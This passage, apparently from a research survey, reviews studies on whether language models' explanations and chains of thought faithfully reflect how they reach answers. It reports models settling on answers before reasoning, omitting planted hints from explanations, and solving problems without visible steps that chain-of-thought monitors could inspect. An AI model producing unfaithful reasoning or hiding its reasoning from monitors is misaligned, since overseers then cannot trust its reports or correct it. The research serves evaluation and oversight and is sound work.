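Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. The objection also applies to SCSuff, whose name refers to self-consistency.

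Sun's thesis includes FaithMATE, a framework for evaluating faithfulness measures for reasoning written before an answer. The underlying study examines how contextual and parametric faithfulness interact when researchers optimize for them. Contextual measures change the text the model reads, while parametric measures change the model's weights, for instance by making it unlearn the knowledge used in a reasoning step. If training a model to do better on one kind of measure also improved its results on the other, both would probably be measuring something in common. If not, a developer could raise a model's score on one and learn little about its score on the other. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task.

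Even agreement between the tests would not prove that they work, because nobody has a record of a model's real reasons to compare the scores with. Tests with planted cues come closest to providing one, since the experimenter knows that the cue changed the answer. SCSuff's agreement with these tests is therefore encouraging, but it covers only influences that someone thought to plant.

### The explanation comes from another run

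The older deletion tests examined highlights computed from a classifier's own behavior, but a self-explanation written after an answer is a new output with its own causes. The 2024 essay *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* describes such an explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt does not solve the problem, because the request for an explanation can affect the answer.

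*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why text alone cannot resolve this. Suppose a planted cue changes a model's answer, but the model's explanation doesn't mention the cue. The process that produced the explanation may never have used the information about the cue, or it may have used it without putting it into words. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so the paper argues that researchers have to examine the model's computation.

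A model could still have access to information about itself that outsiders lack. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show such access. In one, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal states, but could not reliably tell it apart from changes to the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet establish that models monitor themselves. Mayne and colleagues did find that a model's own explanations had a small advantage over another model's, which is a reason to keep looking for such access.

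Some uses of an explanation don't depend on the answer to this question. If a model claims that it would have called the Spielberg review negative without the words "enjoyed every minute", we can test the claim by running the model repeatedly on a natural rewording that omits them, even if the model only guessed. If it claims that it weighed the reviewer's enjoyment against the thin plot and found the enjoyment more important, deleting either phrase can show that the phrase affects the label, but not that the model weighed one against the other.

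## Does a model's answer depend on the reasoning it writes first?

Unlike an explanation written after an answer, a chain of thought comes early enough to influence it. Whether it does depends on what else the model can draw on, as three small diagrams show:

```
Pipeline             question → rationale
                     rationale → answer

Self-rationalizing   question → answer
                     question + answer → rationale

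Chain of thought     question → reasoning
                     question + reasoning → answer
```

In a pipeline, the question can affect the answer only through the rationale. A language model that reasons before answering can still read the question when it writes the answer, so its answer may depend on the reasoning, the question or both.

The closest older design is CAGE, in which BERT also read both the question and the explanation, but received the explanation only as text. A language model uses the same network to write its reasoning and its answer, and it keeps the internal states it computed for every earlier word. Its answer can therefore depend on something it worked out while reading the question but never wrote down.

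### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

A dominant selector settles on a label and then passes on words that support it. Similarly, a language model might settle on "positive" for the Spielberg review because of the director's name, then write three sentences about how much the reviewer enjoyed the film.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters settle on an answer before writing their reasoning. They used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity just before the reasoning began. They scored the probe by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two possible answers. The accuracy figures below are averages over the five models.

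| Task | AUC of the probe | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot anachronisms in a statement | 0.99 to 1.00 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Judge whether social behavior is acceptable | 0.99 to 1.00 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 0.81 to 0.96 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows from premises | 0.69 to 0.88 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

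On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly, and reasoning hardly changed accuracy. Answers on the logic task were the hardest to predict, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote. On the sports questions, reasoning raised accuracy by nine points even though the probe did fairly well, so an answer that the probe can predict may still change as the model reasons.

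Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' internal activity towards "yes" or "no" while the models reasoned, which changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one case, the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then gave the answer that this false statement supports. The example shows that a model can invent a premise to fit an answer, but not how often models do so without being pushed. Because the push continued throughout the reasoning, the experiment also cannot prove that the earlier state alone fixed the answer.

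Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. To track each model's answer, the researchers used a probe, stopped the model partway and made it answer, and asked another model whether the text so far had reached a conclusion.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning, with zero meaning they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.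 For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the reader lagged behind the probe even on hard questions.

They call the early-settled reasoning "performative". That may be too harsh when a model has a likely answer and is checking it, but the text can still mislead a reader about how open the question was. Some of the reasoning is meaningful, since backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

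Much of a model's later reasoning seems unnecessary for its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often went from shifting guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stopped reasoning. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

A probe can also pick up the candidate a model is about to name next instead of its final answer. A model about to write "it could be Sweden" may contain a strong trace of "Sweden" without having chosen it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates these two signals. On the study's synthetic puzzles, a probe applied before the reasoning did no better than chance.

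### Problems that need the written steps

The comparison with highlights fails when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing. A sentiment classifier could read the whole review, and selecting three words from it added no computing power. Written reasoning can add computing power because a transformer, which performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Suppose a problem starts with a number and applies 50 operations, each depending on the previous result. A model that cannot do all 50 at once has to write some of the results down.

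*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) turns this into a theorem. The model reasons as usual, but the experimenter then replaces the reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it:

load-bearing gap = accuracy with its own reasoning − accuracy with the replacement

On the most strictly sequential tasks, the replacement reduces accuracy to the best that a transformer could achieve without reasoning, however it was trained, so the content of the reasoning must matter. The older free-text models had no comparable guarantee unless their designers hid the question. But the theorem doesn't show that a person would understand the content correctly, and it doesn't apply to problems that the model can solve without written reasoning.

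Models can solve a growing range of problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do this for competition problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, because models that predict text better also reason better without written steps.

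### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

The most direct test of dependence is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) did this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The answer often stayed the same, and larger models' answers sometimes did not depend on the reasoning.

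Removing a model's reasoning and replacing it with different reasoning can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the answer depends on it. When Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning and left three dots in its place, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead supplied reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, even though the models did not need any reasoning to answer them.

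Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested single steps. Suppose the question is how many seats are free in a cinema with 12 rows of 15 seats if 38 are taken. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Take reasoning that led to the right answer: "12 × 15 = 180, and 180 − 38 = 142."
2. Change one step to "12 × 15 = 170" and delete everything after it.
3. Make the model continue from there.

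The model may follow the error and answer 132, correct it openly, or answer 142 without mentioning the error. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers altered numbers in GSM8K and inserted false statements in the other two datasets. To separate the effect of error type from that of difficulty, they also tested each dataset with the other type of error. False statements misled the model in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while altered numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of error. The wrong continuations also repeated more of the inserted material, which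 suggests that the model had used it, rather than just going wrong as a model near its limit might after any disruption. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed fewer errors overall.

Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that on easy tasks the reasoning "carries no signal" because the model ignores it. A model that notices and corrects a mistake has read the step, and the study could not reliably distinguish correcting an error from ignoring it. The share of the remaining continuations counted as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the model that judged them.

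Redundancy can also hide a step's importance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after an experimenter alters an important step, models can recover the right answer from other steps. Deletion tests had the same problem with the comment that contained two insults.

The stated conclusion can also hide the effect of the steps. If an experimenter puts an error in "12 × 15 = 180" but leaves "so 142 seats are free" at the end, the model can copy the final number. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models reading completed reasoning favored the stated answer over the steps. But when the researchers stopped models partway through writing, the answer was rarely available early and emerged gradually. Tests on finished reasoning can therefore miss steps that mattered while the model was writing.

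A more informative test alters a reasoning step in a way that should lead to one particular wrong answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses this test. In the cinema example, an answer of 132 would be good evidence that the model used the altered step, whereas 97 might only mean that the change caused some other error. Because the choice of test matters, Sun's FaithMATE framework evaluates the measures themselves.

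### Text whose effect differs from its meaning

A Trojan explanation influences the predictor in a way its reader would not expect. The clearest counterpart in recent work is text that reads like reasoning but has no measurable effect. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) identified steps of this kind and replaced them with text of the same length from other problems. Across 1,733 cases, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, no more than would be expected by chance. Replacing other steps in the same way did reduce accuracy.

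Conversely, text can help even when its meaning has nothing to do with the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had models process filler, such as counting or the digits of pi, before answering, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Preventing the filler from drawing on the earlier text changed accuracy by at most one or two points and left most of the gain, so hidden work on the question at the filler positions seems unlikely to explain it.

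These results show that a sentence's meaning is a poor guide to its effect on the model's answer. Neither shows a model hiding its answer in a code, as the selector did when it chose one pixel to identify a digit. We also can't judge the reasoning by whether the answer is correct, since a model can reach a correct answer after writing an invalid derivation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses school mathematics to check answers and derivations separately.

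### Planting a hint

Changing the reasoning can show whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the reasoning leaves out something else that affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues tested for such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding features to prompts to bias models towards certain answers. The models often justified those answers without mentioning the added features. The test is similar to planting the word "supposedly" in a review and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

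Reasoning models are still easy to influence with hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 of them, and the share of answers that hints changed ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

The models disclose hints more often in their reasoning than in their final responses. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The reasoning referred to the hint in about 88% of these cases, but the final response did so in only about 33%.

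The 88% figure is generous because it comes from a keyword search. "The professor suggests B, but I should check" would count, even if the model then presented B as its own conclusion. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The two figures may differ partly because a model can mention a hint without admitting its influence. Hase and Potts showed that training can increase such admissions for planted cues.

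An experimenter can also plant the hint inside the reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted instructions to leave an expected name out of the answer, for example to avoid Einstein because "his name has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups". As the title suggests, these instructions can change the answer without being mentioned in the model's later explanation. The answer then depends on the reasoning, but the explanation is unfaithful.

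### Making the answer depend on the reasoning alone

Researchers can restore the older guarantee by hiding the question when the model answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning. It then receives only the reasoning and has to produce the answer. Training rewards reasoning that makes the right answer more likely than the original model's reasoning does:

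reward = log P(answer | new reasoning) − log P₀(answer | original model's reasoning)

Here P₀ is the probability that the original model assigns. On addition problems, the model listed the numbers and guessed a total before training, but added them one at a time afterward. The table compares the method with similar training in which the model could still see the question.

| Dataset | Question visible | Reasoning only | Change in points |
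|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.7% | 55.5% | −13.2 |
| GSM8K | 63.3% | 57.1% | −6.2 |
| SVAMP, simple word problems | 43.3% | 42.3% | −1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 97.0% | 98.0% | +1.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 78.6% | 79.9% | +1.3 |

The average drop is under four points, but it varies widely, as it did when Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the question from models that read human rationales. A written calculation can contain everything the next step needs, but reasoning about an exam question may omit details of wording that the answer depends on.

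The model could still choose an answer while reading the question and then write it into its reasoning. Viteri and colleagues argue that it can't do this on hard problems, because it needs the written steps to find the answer. They also report that Llama's reasoning helped other models, including the much older GPT-2, which would be unlikely to understand a private code. But the first argument doesn't cover easy questions, where Boppana and colleagues found that the answer was available from the start. Hiding the question guarantees that the answer came from the text, but the text may still not describe how the model chose it.

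*CASE* (2026) uses a weaker restriction. It blocks attention from the answer to the original instruction, but lets the answer draw on the model's internal states from the reasoning. The model computed those states while it could still read the instruction, so they may contain information that the written reasoning does not. The recurrent networks in the attention dispute had a similar problem. Viteri and colleagues avoid it by passing on only the text.

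The same idea can be applied with instructions alone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had language models judge pairs of summaries by first writing notes with quotations from the source, then scoring the summaries from those notes without changing the notes. In tests on 1,000 summaries, this made the rankings and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels about where a summary came from. However, the instruction does not guarantee that a model uses only the notes. The model can still read any labels left in the conversation, and a label may already have affected the notes. Moving the notes to a new session would solve only the first problem.

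## Do people decide better when they are shown rationales?

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH's highlights on people as well as on a classifier. For each of 100 film reviews and 100 true-or-false examples from MultiRC, three crowdworkers saw only the highlighted part of the text, chose a label and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The majority's label counted as the answer.

| Highlight | Accuracy, film reviews | Confidence | Accuracy, MultiRC | Confidence |
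|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99% | 3.44 | 87% | 3.50 |
| FRESH, one continuous passage | 92% | 3.31 | 69% | 2.78 |
| 2016 model, one continuous passage | 88% | 3.39 | 57% | 2.90 |
| Random continuous passage | 84% | 3.18 | 65% | 2.85 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 3.23 | 65% | 2.60 |
| Random separate words | 65% | 2.09 | 58% | 2.56 |

Accuracy with the film highlights was 92%, compared with 50% for guessing, since each task has two labels. The highlights cover 30% of a review, or more than 200 words on average, and reviewers tend to repeat their opinions. A random passage of that length was enough for 84% accuracy, so only the other eight points can come from FRESH's choice of passage. On MultiRC the difference is four texts out of 100, which could easily be chance.

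On MultiRC, people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They made the most mistakes with the 2016 model's passages, yet were slightly more confident with them than with FRESH's passages or random ones.

The crowdworkers never saw a model's prediction, so the study tested whether a highlight contains enough evidence for a person to choose a label, but not whether it helps people notice when a model is wrong.

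### Better decisions or more agreement?

Many earlier studies seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions with an AI's advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, and accepting every answer would have raised it to 87.0%.

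Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or to answer 20 questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for reviews and a short written argument for LSAT questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

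On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer reached 88%. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing obvious errors.

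They also tried showing evidence for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those examples, but their final answers were not significantly better. A person who rejects the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has to choose among three others.

Better-looking highlights did not improve decisions either, even though more participants found the AI useful. On beer reviews, 70% found it useful when one of the researchers had picked the highlights by hand, compared with 57% when it gave only its answer and confidence.

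### Can a rationale teach people the answer?

A free-text rationale can supply a fact that the reader doesn't know. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had five crowdworkers answer each question, read a model's rationale and answer again. They used StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice dataset, and avoided tasks like e-SNLI, where people already did better than models. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two versions of T5. The table sorts the rationales by the majority's answers.

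| Majority's answers | Name in the study | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the rationale, right after | Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right before and after | Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Wrong after | Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |

The last row combines people who were wrong all along with people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the rationale, so these shares don't show whether the rationales helped overall. If the rationales turned a right answer into a wrong one on more than 17.8% of the StrategyQA questions, they did more harm than good.

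A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to whether its rationales were useful. On StrategyQA, the smaller T5 answered 67.0% of questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60.0%, but 20.3% of GPT-3's rationales were useful, compared with 15.1% of T5's. Joshi and colleagues then trained the smaller T5 to write rationales that helped other models answer related questions. This raised its share of useful rationales to 17.0%, while its accuracy fell by two points.

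A rationale could also count as useful when it was false. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. People switched to the right answer, "yes", after reading the false claim that the movement "began in the late 1600's". The same rationale would mislead someone who wanted to know whether Isaac Newton could have read those works.

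### Accepting right and wrong answers from language models

More recent experiments separately measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual yes/no questions each, along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with links to three real sources, and some with both.

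| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only the answers, people preferred the wrong ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by six points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten.

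How much explanations help overall depends on how often the model is right. When half of the answers were wrong, explanations raised people's accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, and sources alone raised it to 52.6%. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been 62.7% without explanations or sources, 72.1% with explanations and 69.2% with sources. Explanations would then have helped more than sources, but people would have scored 90% by accepting every answer.

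Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation by asking high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each condition had 25 participants, and each participant saw four right and four wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
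|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments, and only weakly, because these raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it may have contained information people could use. Two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, each by about seven points. All of these differences are tentative because the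 study had so few participants.

Participants also rated whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases and R1's own reasoning in 56.5%, even though a different model had written the arguments after R1 answered. When they found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they did not find it helpful.

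*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also found that people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Its 50 participants preferred more elaborate presentations of a model's reasoning but found errors more easily in simpler chains of thought. Some of the preferred formats led people to see errors in correct reasoning, or left them highly trusting and reluctant to check.

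A language model's arguments can sway people even on commonsense questions. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to such questions were. On average, an answer's rating rose when people were shown a model's argument for it and fell when they were shown an argument against it.

### Is practical use a better criterion?

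Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their actionability as well as their plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is actionable if it helps people make informed decisions and take effective action. For example, a medical model might give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They argue for this approach but don't test it. The results for two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment offer it some support.

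One objection to using actionability ratings is that people can find an explanation actionable and then act on it wrongly. Kim and colleagues measured actionability by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether a response helped them determine their final answer. Adding an explanation raised the rating from 2.56 to 5.14 when the response's answer was right and from 2.91 to 5.32 when it was wrong. A developer couldn't learn from such ratings whether users were making better decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, which would reveal the problem if the researchers analyzed right and wrong answers separately.

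Their position on faithfulness is harder to defend. They call self-explanations "questionably faithful" but potentially highly actionable, yet also hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If so, nobody can show that an explanation is safe to act on without first finding a way to test its faithfulness.

That requirement seems too strict for the doctor, who can check the cited evidence in the patient's notes regardless of what led the model to its suggestion. It is reasonable for someone contesting a refused loan, who needs to know what the lender's model relied on, which a sound argument for refusing the loan would not show.

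### Checking the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant for this purpose. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, the person can check it in seconds, regardless of how the AI found it.

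Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations allowed this kind of check. In all five cases where they did, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The other 24 showed either no such gain or no clear sign that the explanations had produced it. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known. Bansal and colleagues had also listed one of the five, a study of quiz questions, as one where the AI would have done better alone.

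In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but most still did, even though spotting the one about Brazil required only simple arithmetic.

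People also have to make the effort to check. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

On this evidence, a rationale helps when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out, and the reader does check. A rationale that only sounds right mostly encourages agreement, which improves decisions when the model is right and can worsen them when it is wrong.

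Highlights meet this condition for some tasks but not others. One sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle a question of fact. The Spielberg review does contain "Enjoyed every minute", but that doesn't rule out a damning verdict elsewhere in the text. The AI wrongly labeled one of Bansal and colleagues' book reviews "positive", and a reader who stopped at the highlighted first sentence could easily have missed the negative ending. To verify the label, that reader would have to read the whole review, which would leave little need for the highlight.
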